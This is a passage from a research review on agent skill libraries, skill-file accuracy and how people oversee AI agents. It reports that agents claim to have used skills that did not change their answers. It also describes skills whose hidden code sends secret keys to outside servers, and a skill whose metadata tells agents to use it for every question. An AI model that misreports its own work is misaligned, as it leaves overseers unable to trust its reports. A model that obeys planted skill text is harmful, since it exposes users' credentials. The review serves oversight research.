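where |·| is the length of a piece of code and the sum covers every solved program π. One set of tasks involves editing words, and some of the solutions need to recognise vowels. Without a library, a program has to spell this out as a or (e or (i or (o or u))), which is nine symbols long if each letter and each "or" counts as one. If four programs contain the expression, it takes up 36 symbols. Storing it once and using a one-symbol reference in each program takes 9 + 4 = 13. If only one program contains it, storing it would take 10 symbols instead of 9, so Stitch would leave it alone.

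Stitch numbers its functions, and the vowel function was number 42. The naming model received the function's code and examples of its use, each under a description of the task it helped to solve. It named the function vowel_regex ("regex" is short for "regular expression", a pattern for matching text). Later names built on this one, so a function that contained "not vowel_regex" became replace_consonant_with_substring.

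The match with a human concept is real, but it depended on people. The word "vowel" appeared in one of the naming model's examples, which had the description "if there is vowel replace that with s". The researchers' tasks required distinguishing vowels from consonants, and the model that wrote the programs could already identify vowels. Grand and colleagues point out that a search without that information would have 26⁵ possible combinations of letters to consider, or about 12 million.

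### What a good name is worth

Grand and colleagues tested the names by removing them. The table shows the average share of test tasks that each version solved over three runs. The tasks involved editing text, answering questions about scenes of coloured objects, and drawing figures.

| Version | Text | Scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no library | 76% | 89% | 32% |
| Language model, library with numbered functions | 53% | 86% | 21% |
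| Language model, library with names and descriptions | 63% | 88% | 21% |
| Language model and search, no library | 77% | 96% | 38% |
| Language model and search, library with names and descriptions (the full system) | 77% | 97% | 49% |

Functions labelled only by number made the language model worse at all three kinds of task. It had to work out what function 42 did from its code and a few examples, much as a person would. Adding names and descriptions recovered about 10 of the 23 points lost on text editing and most of the small loss on scenes, but none of the loss on drawing. Grand and colleagues attribute the failure on drawing to mistakes in the documentation, such as describing lengths as doubling when they stay constant.

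The names mostly made up for a problem the library had created. Even with names, the library didn't help the language model until the researchers added the systematic search. The full system then clearly beat the version without a library only on drawing, where its results varied a lot between runs.

A function can still capture something useful about a set of tasks even if its name is poor. In another test, the researchers froze each library and searched for solutions without using natural language, so the names could not affect the results. With LILO's library, the search solved 64% of the text tasks, 93% of the scene tasks and 41% of the drawing tasks. With only the programming language's built-in functions, it solved 22%, 29% and 1%.

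### Tools that stay on the shelf

A library is supposed to save an agent from solving the same problem twice. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) checked whether the libraries in two mathematics systems did this. The designers of both systems had reported better results than simpler methods achieved, and had credited the libraries.

The first was LEGO-Prover, whose library had grown to more than 20,000 lemmas. In the published logs of its successful attempts, 1,233 lemmas appeared in the prompts that produced the final proofs. Exactly one of these appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. Searching for the lemmas' names instead, to allow for small edits, raised the number of reused lemmas to six.

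A lemma might still help as an example to imitate. To test this, the researchers gave each problem its own library, so nothing could pass from one problem to another. On 12 problems, over two trials, this version solved only one problem fewer than the original.

The second system, TroVE, writes Python programs to answer maths questions. It makes 15 attempts at each question and takes the most common answer. In five attempts it ignores its library, in five it must write a new helper function, and in five it may use functions already in the library. When the researchers ran it on 3,201 questions, its final libraries contained 15 functions. Two of them appeared again in correct solutions, is_perfect_square once and is_prime twice.

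Few discovered skills have clearer names than these two. A person could say exactly what each should do and check it in seconds. But a supervisor who read the library to learn how TroVE solves problems would have learned almost nothing, because TroVE solved nearly all of them without reusing any skills.

When the researchers replaced the five attempts that use the library with more attempts of the other two kinds, accuracy rose on three of the four subjects they tested. Accuracy fell slightly on geometry, where the library held only import statements, which load existing Python packages.

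### Where the gains came from

If these systems barely reuse their skills, something else must explain their results. Two later papers point to computation.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) compared LEGO-Prover with a simpler method that turns the proof into formal code in one go and tries again if it fails. On a fifth of the test problems, using GPT-4o and 50 attempts per problem, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% and the simpler method 23.1%. But each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much as an attempt with the simpler method, partly because the system does a lot of background work to improve its library. With equal budgets, LEGO-Prover had nine attempts per problem and solved 23.8%, which is within the margin of error of the simpler method's result. With o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, each LEGO-Prover attempt cost 14 times as much as one with the simpler method.

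The study also looked for signs of the same lemma in more than one proof, including edited copies. Retrieved lemmas were no more likely to show such signs than lemmas the system had never retrieved. For some problems, the system retrieved no lemma that it also retrieved for another problem, so it had no opportunity to reuse one.

Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TROVE on MATH*, did the same for TroVE. In the original comparison, TroVE scored 20% and direct programming 12%. With 15 attempts per question, direct programming reached 24%. The researchers also corrected a fault in how TroVE picked its final answer, which raised its score to 25%. The remaining one-point gap was not significant.

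Writing a helper function may be worthwhile even if nobody uses it again. Sesterhenn and colleagues counted how many questions each kind of attempt could solve if a perfect judge picked the best answer. The attempts that had to write a new function solved the most. Of all the questions, 8% were solved only by these attempts, compared with 6% only by attempts that ignored the library and 4% only by attempts that could draw on it. A possible reason is that writing a function makes the model separate the general method from the numbers in the question. If so, the function is a step in solving one problem, and calling it a skill overstates its role.

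All three papers share an author, Ian Berlot-Attwell, and cover only two systems. The tasks may also have offered little to reuse. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the maths questions are too varied and that standard Python packages already contain most of what the questions have in common. A robot that has to pick up hundreds of objects is a better test of reuse.

### A few skills do most of the work

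Wang and colleagues gave five language models up to 330 simulated robot tasks, such as putting an object in a bowl. Each task started in a fresh workspace, and the models kept only a library of code skills and written notes from the best program for each finished task. The researchers also ran the same models without a library for the same amount of time. A separate judge tested the final programs from starting positions the agents had never seen. Matching time makes this comparison fairer than the original ones for LEGO-Prover and TroVE, but it doesn't equalise all resources, such as tokens.

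The library helped most when a model could already do some of the tasks. Where a model succeeded between 30% and 80% of the time without a library, adding one raised its success rate by 12.0 percentage points on average. The gain was 3.0 points below 30%, where models had little worth saving to a library, and 0.9 points above 80%, where they had little room to improve.

In one example, the model Kimi-k3 had to put a Rubik's cube and a banana into a bowl. Without a skill library, its program turned the gripper to match the banana's recorded orientation, but the fingers came down on top of the fruit, and the program failed all ten tests. With a library, its program reused a skill from an earlier banana task. The skill found the banana's long axis and gripped the banana across it, and the program passed all ten tests.

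Programs used the library's skills very unevenly. The most used tenth of skills accounted for 40% to 68% of all uses, and the final programs imported only 16% to 21% of the stored skills. For example, 66 later programs imported a skill for picking up a bowl by its rim, which Claude Opus 5 had written because the bowl was wider than the gripper. Routines for moving and grasping transferred to a second simulator, but solutions to whole tasks did not.

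An auditor of such an agent could therefore start with a small part of its library. But import counts miss some of the library's influence. Another model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, imported library code in only about a third of its programs for one group of tasks, yet the library raised its score on those tasks by 18 points. The programs that copied most from the inherited notes did worse than those that copied nothing. The model seems to have read the library and then written its own version. Import counts can also overstate a skill's importance, because a program may import a skill that makes no difference to the result.

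The skills people recognise most easily may not be the most useful. GPT-5.6-sol's library consisted largely of recipes for locating objects and helpers named after tasks. A person skimming both libraries might find those task names more familiar than Opus's routine for checking how far a gripper has closed. But on the hardest group of tasks, GPT-5.6-sol scored 60.6% with Opus's library, 42.4% with its own, and 46.9% with none.

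Libraries can also preserve mistakes. In one SEAR run, Opus wrote a check for whether it had placed an object correctly, which worked like a termination function in the options framework. The agent had calibrated the check on 16 attempts, only three of which failed, and in all three the object hadn't moved. The check later returned success 699 times and was wrong 91% of the time. It also ended 637 attempts before the robot could try another grasp. The agent recorded the check's verdict as a fact, and every later session inherited it.

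### Same concept, different name

Wang and colleagues also report that separate runs produce the same concepts under different names. If so, this would be some of the best evidence for stable skills in the field. By contrast, the options that Vereecken and colleagues discovered changed with the random seed, and DIAYN's codes can swap meanings when someone retrains the agent. A grasping routine that reappears in every run would be worth a supervisor's time to learn.

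However, the claim is only part of one sentence in an appendix. The researchers don't say how many skills recurred or how they decided that two skills were the same. Agreement between runs would also be less surprising if they shared a language model, tasks and tools.

An auditor could test the claim by comparing skills by behavior rather than by name. If one run has a skill called pinch_across_axis and another has grasp_narrow_side, the auditor can call both on the same objects and compare where the fingers close. Comparing every pair this way would show which skills recur across runs, much as the Hungarian method pairs discovered labels with human ones. It would also reveal skills that share a name but behave differently.

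### When models write their own instructions

Many agents now use skill files, which contain instructions, often with scripts attached. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help on tasks such as analysing flood risk or preparing a financial report. They compared agents with no skill files, agents with human-written files and agents with files that a model had written for itself.

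The results have changed between versions of the paper, and Tao and colleagues later added a fourth kind, which an agent improves through repeated testing. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed.

| Test | No skill | Self-written | Human-written | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, February 2026, average of five set-ups | 22.3% | 21.0% | 38.8% | – |
| SkillsBench, later version, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% | – |
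| SkillsBench, later version, Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% | – |
| SkillsBench, later version, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% | – |
| Skill∞, Codex with GPT-6 Luna | 45.5% | 42.9% | 56.4% | 60.7% |

Human-written skills helped in every row, while skills the models wrote for themselves led to slightly or clearly worse results than having no skills. The human-written files often supplied professional knowledge. For the flood task, the file named the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and explained how to fit it, and the average success rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%. The human-written files were also unusually good, because the researchers chose them from the top quarter of those they had rated.

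In the first version of the self-written test, from February, an agent wrote down relevant procedures and then solved the task itself. In the second, one agent wrote the skill files and another, which had not seen the first one's reasoning, solved the task. Because the setups differ, the larger deficit in the second version doesn't show that newer models write worse skills.

It also reflects more than the quality of the writing. Li and colleagues examined 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, and in ten of them the solving agent never listed, read or mentioned the files. With Claude Code, writing the files sometimes used up time that the agent needed for the task. Some files contained errors that the solving agent accepted without question. In the clearest success, the file named the exact faulty parts of the program that the agent had to fix, so it would be no use on another task.

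### Testing and revising changes the result

Tao and colleagues' method begins with a nearly empty skill file. An agent uses it to try some training tasks, and a second agent reads the record to find out what went wrong. The second agent then writes one or two revised versions, tests them and sends them to a separate reviewer, also a language model. The second agent produces up to four revisions for each skill. The researchers then measure the result on separate trials.

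This turned model-written skills from a slight handicap into an advantage of 15 points over no skill and 4 points over the human-written files. Model-written skills also beat the human-written files with a different language model (66.5% against 61.2%) and with a different agent program (56.9% against 53.3%). Models that can test and revise their work are therefore an exception to the February paper's conclusion that models cannot reliably write the procedures they benefit from.

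People's files still did better in three fields: cybersecurity (68.6% against 51.4%), natural science (67.1% against 57.1%) and finance (37.8% against 26.7%). The optimised files had their biggest lead in mathematics (92% against 40%), but that category has only five tasks.

The contest also favoured the optimiser because its instructions let it read the tests and reference solutions for the training tasks. SkillsBench required human authors to write general guidance without referring to the benchmark's details. Part of an optimised skill's lead may therefore come from information about what the tests check, which helps in passing similar tests but may matter less in ordinary work.

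### Can a person still read an optimised skill?

Optimisation rewards skills that help an agent succeed, whether or not people can understand them. Tao and colleagues call their approach interpretable, but they measured success rates and cost and did not test whether people could understand the results.

The paper does print the written instructions from one optimised skill, which clearly explain how an agent should export the parts of a three-dimensional scene. One rule assigns each object to its nearest named group, and another explains how to put every part in the right position. A programmer could follow the instructions and could probably spot a mistake. A reader can also check the agent's record of why it made the change, what it expected to happen and what result would prove it wrong.

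The instructions are only part of the skill, however. They tell the agent to run a script that does the exporting, but the paper doesn't print the script, so readers can't check it. The description at the top both explains the skill and prompts agents to load it. Agents see only a skill's name and description before deciding whether to load it, and the optimiser can rewrite the description to make loading more likely. The printed description includes the advice "Load before inspecting files or running commands", which helps the agent load the skill at the right moment but doesn't help a person understand what the skill does.

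Results from SkillsBench suggest that individual skills may stay short. Tasks with compact or medium-length skill files improved by about 20 points, while the five tasks with the longest files improved by only 0.7 points. The tasks differed in other ways too, so length may not be the cause. But if long files are less useful, optimising only for success would favour shorter ones.

Whole libraries are harder to read than single skills. In the SEAR experiments, newer versions replaced 96 to 133 skills in each run's library. Some agents trained a separate model to control the robot instead of writing the control program themselves. On the hardest tasks, these agents' note files reached a median of 180,000 characters, roughly 30,000 words. Some of the notes recorded repeated tests of the same model, whose scores differed only by chance.

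One printed example can't show whether optimised skills usually stay readable. A better test would give people the first and last versions of many skills, without saying which was which, and ask them to predict what an agent would do with each on a new task. If their predictions were less accurate or took much longer with the last versions, optimisation would have made the skills more useful to the agent but harder for people to understand.

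## Test whether a skill's name tells the truth

A skill file has a name, a description and often some code, so a person can form an expectation about the skill before the agent runs. That expectation may be wrong because the file contains something its description doesn't cover, which a person can discover by reading the file. It may also be wrong because the agent reports using an accurately described skill that made no difference to its answer. Detecting this requires an experiment on the agent.

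### What skill files leave out

Anthropic published the skill file format in October 2025. Nine months later, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026), in *GitSkills*, collected 3.8 million skill files from public code repositories. Agents use the files' descriptions to decide which ones to load, and no compiler checks that choice.

About half the files are exact copies of another file in the collection, so a wrong description can spread widely. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) traced 3,709 skills that developers had copied from a public registry into their own projects, and found that 53% never changed afterwards. Gao, Baltes and colleagues point out that a person who reads outdated instructions may notice and work around them, whereas an agent acts on them.

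He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?*, looked for undisclosed behaviour in 4,556 skills that contain code. They give the example of a skill that supposedly reads and analyses files, but whose code also reads a secret key and sends it to an outside server. Two of the researchers independently read every skill. In 9.4% of them, the code did something relevant to security that wasn't covered anywhere in the instruction file, so a supervisor who read all the instructions would still have missed it. The most common case was undisclosed use of passwords or keys, which the code then sent to an outside service.

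In another 24.3% of skills, the code was only more specific than the text. For example, the text might mention writing a report but not the folder where the code saves it. He and colleagues sensibly don't count this as a mismatch, because any description short enough to be useful leaves something out.

Skill files can also describe behaviour that the code doesn't provide. In *SkillConsist*, Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had people review 633 skills, the 500 most downloaded from the registry ClawHub and 133 from a collection built to study attacks. The reviewers found 442 mismatches. In 218 cases the described behaviour was missing, in 183 the code conflicted with the description, and in only 41 the code did something undeclared.

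A name can also be true but incomplete. *SkillSpec* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for making audiobooks, with a function called concatenate_audio that joins several recordings into one and then deletes the originals.

### Why the estimates run from 9% to 80%

The highest estimate comes from Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*. They listed 29 capabilities, such as reading files or using the network, and compared the ones each skill's metadata declares with the ones its code and instructions use. A skill has a mismatch if it uses a capability it doesn't declare or declares one it doesn't use. For example, a skill that declares that it reads files and uses the network, but actually reads files and passwords, has two mismatches, the undeclared reading of passwords and the declared but unused network access.

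By this measure, 80.0% of 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry had at least one mismatch. Wu and colleagues treat the instructions as part of what the skill does, so they count a capability as undeclared if it appears in the instructions but not in the metadata, whereas He and colleagues would count it as disclosed. Wu and colleagues' classifier attributed 81.1% of the mismatches it labelled to oversight and the rest to hostile intent.

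The table includes one more study, by Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*.

| Study | Skills | What counts | Share affected | Who made the final judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 4,556 with code | Undisclosed behaviour relevant to security | 9.4% | People |
| Zhang and colleagues | 515 | Failure to do what the skill is meant to do | 46.4% | People |
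| Meng and colleagues | 500 most downloaded | Missing, conflicting or undeclared behaviour | 51.8% | People |
| Fan and colleagues | 575 | Conflicts among text, code and surroundings | 67.0% | People |
| Wu and colleagues | 49,943 | Any difference between declared and used capabilities | 80.0% | Software |

These figures are based on different collections and definitions, so they don't show that the problem is growing or that one registry is worse than another. An auditor who quotes one should also give the definition used.

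It is also easier to tell that a file has a mismatch than to find the mismatch. Meng and colleagues' software had an F1 of 88% at identifying files with a mismatch, but 63% at locating the mismatch itself. A supervisor who is warned about a file may still have to read its code to find the problem.

### A mismatch need not cause a failure

Fan and colleagues confirmed 1,182 mismatches in their 575 skills. One skill draws charts with D3, a programming library. Its documentation requires sorting the data first, so that the order of the elements doesn't depend on the order of the input, but an example script doesn't sort it. Anyone who reads the files can see this conflict, but they can't tell from the files whether a chart will come out wrong.

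The researchers built 49 tasks, each designed to make an agent run into one mismatch. Three models attempted every task with no skill, with the original skill, and with a copy of the skill with only that mismatch fixed. A program checked the results, and the table shows the average share of checks passed.

| Model | No skill | Original skill | Repaired skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.4% | 74.1% | 87.7% |
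| Qwen3.6-35B | 49.8% | 70.7% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.9% | 87.0% | 89.3% |

Even a flawed skill was much better than none, and how much the repair helped depended on the model. In 441 runs with the original skill, the agents read the file 428 times. The mismatch led to a failure in 97 runs, where a relevant check failed with the original skill but passed with the repaired one. Haiku failed this way in 30% of its runs and DeepSeek in 12%. In another 155 runs, the agent ran into the mismatch and still passed.

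Promised behavior that was missing from the code caused 41 of the 97 failures, more than any other kind of mismatch. Agents recovered in 13 of 18 runs when the text and the code directly contradicted each other. A contradiction may be easier to notice because the file contains both the claim and the code that conflicts with it.

These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks that would trigger the mismatches. A single pair of runs can also differ by chance, and some repairs seem to have made the skill worse. In 103 runs, both versions failed relevant checks, and in 28 of those the repaired skill failed more checks than the original.

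Fan and colleagues also mostly excluded undocumented capabilities, which they consider typically harmless but which are the kind of mismatch that should worry a supervisor most. They checked only the finished work, so a skill that secretly sends a password to an outside server could pass every check. Their finding that agents often get round a bad description is therefore reassuring about task results but not about hidden behaviour.

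A successful task can also hide defects in a skill file, because, as Zhang and colleagues warn, a capable agent may make up for them as it works. An auditor who sees only the finished task might then trust the skill's description too much, and a weaker agent might later fail with the same file.

### Who wrote the files?

Most of these studies don't separate skills that people wrote from skills that agents wrote. Fan and colleagues describe their 87 skills from SkillsBench as written by hand. Their other 488 are community-maintained skills from public repositories. Zhang and colleagues also took some of their skills from SkillsBench. Jiang and colleagues list OpenClaw's skills as partly self-generated and partly from the community. Destefanis and colleagues leave counting agent-written skills to future research.

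The percentages therefore can't serve as error rates for discovered skills. But human authorship doesn't prevent mismatches, since 64.4% of the hand-written SkillsBench skills had at least one, close to the 67.4% for the repository skills.

The checking method applies to generated skills better than the numbers do, because generated skills come in the same format. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) compared instruction files for 75 tasks. The median length was 165 lines for human-written files, 89 for Claude Code's, 128 for Codex's and 310 for those from the paper's own system. Claude Code and Codex more often added separate scripts. In Fan and colleagues' repository sample, 85.8% of skills with scripts or other extra files had a mismatch, compared with 59.4% of those with text alone. If the same is true of generated skills, it makes sense to check the ones with scripts first.

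Options and numbered skill codes come with no description. When an observer names one, an auditor has to check that name against the skill's behaviour, as with labels for features inside networks.

### Ask only after the answer is fixed

Suppose a file passes all these checks and an agent reports that it used the skill. Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, tested such reports with a protocol called BACKTRACE:

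1. The agent solves a problem without the skill.
2. The agent solves the same problem with the skill, under the same settings.
3. Once each answer is fixed, a separate request asks which skills the agent used.
4. The researchers compare the two answers, then compare the result with the agent's report.

Reliance is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 otherwise. Attribution is 1 if the agent reports using the skill and 0 otherwise. The agent is asked about the skill only after it answers, because the question might otherwise affect the answer.

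Twelve models worked on 300 logic problems, and six of them also worked on 283 competition mathematics problems. The logic problems use invented words so that a model can't rely on memory. In one, Alex is a numpus, every numpus is a lorpusoid, every lorpusoid is a shumpusling, and every shumpusling is loud. The question is whether Alex is loud, and the rules show that he is.

Without a skill, Qwen2.5-14B got this problem wrong. The researchers then gave it a skill called Problem Formalization, which was not meant for this kind of problem. The model answered correctly but listed the skill as unused. Hu and colleagues call this silent uptake. When an agent instead reports using a skill that didn't change its answer, they call it performative use.

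Performative use was far more common. When logic problems came with a suitable skill, the models reported using it 97% to 100% of the time, but removing it changed 1% to 56% of their answers. In mathematics, they reported using it 87% to 100% of the time, and removing it changed 7% to 20% of answers. The order of the questions doesn't explain this, because the models reported using the skill just as often when they gave the answer and the report together.

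### Swap the name, then the procedure

The skill suited to the logic problems, Forward Chaining, instructs the agent to apply each rule only from its condition to its conclusion. A second skill, Contradiction Checking, instructs the agent to test an answer by trying to prove its opposite.

In the name swap, the agent receives the forward-chaining procedure under the title "Contradiction Checking". In the content swap, it receives the contradiction-checking procedure under the title "Forward Chaining". The content swap should work about as well as the original skill if the title matters most, and the name swap should do so if the procedure matters most.

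The table shows the results for GPT-5.4-mini on the logic problems.

| What the model received | Correct answers | Answers that differ from those without a skill | Reports using the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 29% | – | – |
| Forward Chaining | 81% | 56% | 100% |
| The same procedure in other words | 84% | 58% | 100% |
| The same procedure, wrong name | 79% | 53% | 100% |
| Another procedure, right name | 28% | 14% | 100% |
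| An irrelevant skill | 28% | 10% | 100% |

The benefit came from the procedure. The model's reports couldn't show this, because the model reported using whatever it was given. A supervisor who saw only the reports would have thought Forward Chaining was working just as well after the researchers replaced its contents.

The evidence that a skill's content matters more than its name is strong for GPT-5.4-mini, but it comes from few models. Only three of the twelve gained more than five percentage points from the original skill on logic, and none did in mathematics, so a swap had little benefit to remove in the other cases. GPT-5.4-mini's gain was also unusually large because it started well below the 50% expected from guessing, on problems in which Hu and colleagues had planted false trails to the wrong answer.

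Another test used a corrupted procedure that let the agent apply rules backwards, for instance to conclude that something is a numpus because it is a lorpusoid. Most models did about as well with this version as with the correct one, but GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 100% without a skill to 81% with the corrupted one. Models may therefore follow some parts of a skill and ignore others.

Average accuracy can hide such effects. When Qwen2.5-7B received the content swap, 42 wrong answers became right and 46 right ones became wrong, but its accuracy fell by only about one point.

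A name still matters when an agent has to choose a skill, as the tests of LILO's numbered functions showed. BACKTRACE gives the agent the skill, so it doesn't test that choice. Wu and colleagues found a real skill that exploits how agents choose. It is presented as a messaging tool, but its metadata instructs the agent to use it for every question a user asks.

### A hundred runs

Hu and colleagues also tested whether an observer could detect reliance from a single run, without the comparison. They tried four signals on 3,600 logic runs, in which 34% of answers depended on the skill.

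| Signal | Share of runs flagged | Share of flagged runs that depend on the skill | Share of dependent runs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports using the skill | 95% | 32% | 90% |
| The reasoning mentions the skill's name | 7% | 37% | 8% |
| The reasoning resembles the skill's text | 49% | 31% | 45% |
| A language model judges that the skill mattered | 76% | 31% | 69% |

An observer who picked runs at random would be right 34% of the time. Three of the signals do slightly worse. The fourth, a mention of the name, does three points better, but it flags only about 250 runs, so the difference could easily be chance. The model acting as judge was given both the skill and the written reasoning, but did no better than a random pick.

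It helps to scale the agents' own reports down to 100 runs and round the figures.

| | Reports using the skill | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer depends on the skill | 31 | 3 | 34 |
| Answer does not | 64 | 2 | 66 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

There are 3 silent uses and 64 empty claims, so the report and the comparison disagree in 67 runs out of 100. Hu and colleagues summarise the overlap in a fidelity score, which runs from 0 to 1:

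fidelity = 2 × both / (2 × both + silent + empty) = 62 / (62 + 3 + 64) ≈ 0.48

The score of 0.48 is slightly below what an agent would get by reporting that it used the skill every time, which is 68 / (68 + 66), or about 0.51. If the reports had no connection with reliance, about 32 of the 95 claims would be right by chance (95 × 0.34), and the actual number is 31. In these runs, the reports would not have helped a supervisor tell which answers depended on the skill.

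### What the comparison misses

The 64 "empty" claims may still be true. Hu and colleagues asked the agents which skills they had used, not which ones had changed their answers. An agent may follow a skill step by step and reach the answer it would have reached anyway. On 200 easier logic problems, eight models got everything right with and without the skill, so all of their claims to have used it counted as empty.

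Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a skill may affect a model's internal calculations without changing its answer, and that the model may have learned an equivalent procedure in training. The comparison is therefore better at showing that a supervisor can learn nothing about the skill's influence from a report than at showing that the report is false.

A changed answer doesn't necessarily show that a model relied on the skill either, because adding any text to a prompt can change what a model does. Excluding the two GPT-5.4 models, which gained the most, the suitable skill changed 24% of the logic answers on average and the irrelevant skill changed 26%. Much of what the study measures as reliance may therefore be sensitivity to extra text. The researchers ran each condition once, and they don't report how often answers would change if they repeated a run without the skill.

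The tests also covered a narrow range of models and skills. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters or came from OpenAI's "nano" and "mini" lines, and were older and smaller than today's leading systems. Stronger models might report their use of skills more accurately, though they could look worse on easy problems, because a skill rarely changes an answer that is already right. The researchers supplied the skills as short written procedures and kept them fixed. An agent that wrote its own skill might have a better record of where the skill came from, or might already know the procedure so well that removing the file changed nothing.

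### When several agents share the work

Hu and colleagues also tested the models in teams. For the logic problems, separate agents handled the facts, the rules, the checking and the final answer, and only one received the skill. Removing the skill changed up to 39% of a team's answers, depending on the model. The team then had to name both the skill and the agent that supplied it, and usually failed. In one case, removing Forward Chaining from the agent in charge of rules reversed the team's answer. The team correctly named that agent, but listed the skills as "logical reasoning" and "derivation".

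Teams in which nobody had a skill still named a skill or a source in 59% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. Some of these entries may only describe ordinary reasoning, as "derivation" does. But a supervisor who read them in a log could easily mistake them for installed skills.

### Run the test on a skill the agent wrote

An auditor could adapt BACKTRACE to a discovered skill, such as the one the robot agent wrote for gripping a banana across its long axis. The auditor should first run the task several times without the skill to see how much the results vary, then run it with the skill and, separately, with an unrelated skill of similar length. If the unrelated skill changes the results as often as the real one, the agent is probably reacting to the extra text.

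The auditor can then rename the skill while keeping its code, and put different code under the old name. The agent should be free to choose from its library in some runs and required to use the skill in others, to separate the name's effect on its choice from the code's effect on its grip. For a robot, the auditor should also record where the fingers close, because comparing only final results would miss a change in grip if the banana still ended up in the bowl.

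## Decide which oversight tasks the skills can support

A skill with clear boundaries and an accurate name can still be of little help to the person responsible for an agent, because oversight involves several tasks. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers described setting limits before an agent starts, planning the work with it, watching it run and reviewing the result. Discovered skills might help a supervisor explain what an agent did, predict what it will do next, approve its plan, block or edit one of its skills, or notice when its behaviour falls outside the known skills. Each use needs a different mix of the five match criteria: boundaries, consistency, prediction, control and reuse.

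### Explaining past behaviour

To summarise a run as "got wood, built a bench, mined stone", a supervisor needs to know where each skill starts and ends, and needs labels that mean the same thing in every run. If the meanings change, the summary will describe things that never happened. To explain why the agent did something, the supervisor also needs evidence that the skill caused the behaviour and didn't just accompany it.

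Zhang and colleagues had people rate their clusters of game behaviour. The highest average, 4.5 out of 5, was for how well the skills in the game Jumper helped people understand the game and the AI's decisions. None of the ratings measured prediction or control. In Jumper, the player searches a cave for a carrot using an on-screen radar. One cluster is described as the agent touching the carrot below it. When the researchers edited the carrot out of a frame from this cluster, the network still put the frame in the same cluster, which suggests that it was relying on the radar. A supervisor who explained the move by saying that the agent saw the carrot would probably be wrong.

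Ratings like these are common. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) complain in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often don't consult people, and those who do often ask for opinions instead of testing what people can do.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether 100 people could identify a Ms. Pac-Man agent's goal from an explanation. They trained agents with four different goals, one of which was to lose a life as fast as possible, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. People were right 53.0% of the time with a video of the agent acting in a similar situation, 34.9% with a forecast of its rewards, 28.7% with a sentence giving its next action, and 22.5% with an image highlighting what had influenced it. How well people thought they understood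 an explanation didn't correlate with their accuracy. None of the explanations used discovered skills, but the result is a reason to show supervisors clips of a skill as well as its name.

### Predicting the next step

Prediction also depends on the skill behaving consistently across runs, because people learn what a skill's name means from earlier runs. They also need to know when the skill ends, because its name is no longer useful after that.

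*SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks well suited to this use. In one test, a simulated robot arm does four kitchen jobs, such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle. The system learns 16 skills, each ten steps long, from recordings. A decision tree then picks the next skill using yes-or-no tests on the positions of the arm and the objects. The tree has 64 end points, while an ordinary decision tree trained to imitate a neural network had nearly 1,000 and completed fewer jobs. SkillTree completed 3.25 of the four jobs on average, about as many as the neural network.

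Anyone can follow a branch of the tree to find the robot's next skill. A typical question on the branch is whether one of the arm's position readings is above 2.06, and the branch ends in a skill number. When Wen and colleagues made the robot use one skill throughout, it could often complete several different jobs, so a person who knows the number can't always tell which object the arm will move. They showed that the tree is small and works well, but didn't test whether people could predict the robot's behaviour.

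People may also prefer hierarchical explanations that don't help them predict what a system will do. In *HiBRIDGE* (2026), a study of a robot that talks with groups of people, participants who saw hierarchical and flat explanations side by side chose the hierarchical ones more often, but neither kind improved their predictions of what the robot would do.

### Approving a plan

Someone who approves a plan has to predict every step before the first one happens. Approval also needs control, because approving a plan is no safeguard if the agent doesn't follow it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the approver must also track the agent's goals, current state and earlier actions, which current interfaces aren't designed to support.

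*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review with 248 people and a language-model assistant that handled six everyday tasks, such as booking flights. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out. Depending on their group, people could edit the plan, intervene while the assistant worked, do both, or do neither.

Three of the plans were flawed, but many people trusted them. For these plans, the groups averaged between 0.03 and 0.27 on a measure of how well trust matched plan quality, where 1 is a perfect match. Editing did not significantly improve these scores. One flawed plan put two transactions into a single step, and the assistant carried out only one of them. Editing raised the success rate on that task from 0% to between 10% and 13%, but it made the three good plans worse on average.

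In another task, the plan was correct, but the assistant usually chose a travel itinerary that didn't meet the user's requirements. It succeeded 3% to 6% of the time when it worked alone and 22% to 23% when people could intervene. Approving the plan couldn't have prevented this failure, because "select an itinerary" is the right step whichever itinerary the assistant selects.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* that a language model's explanations made people more accurate at judging plans but had little effect on trust. Watching the agent as well as its plan is hard. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly.

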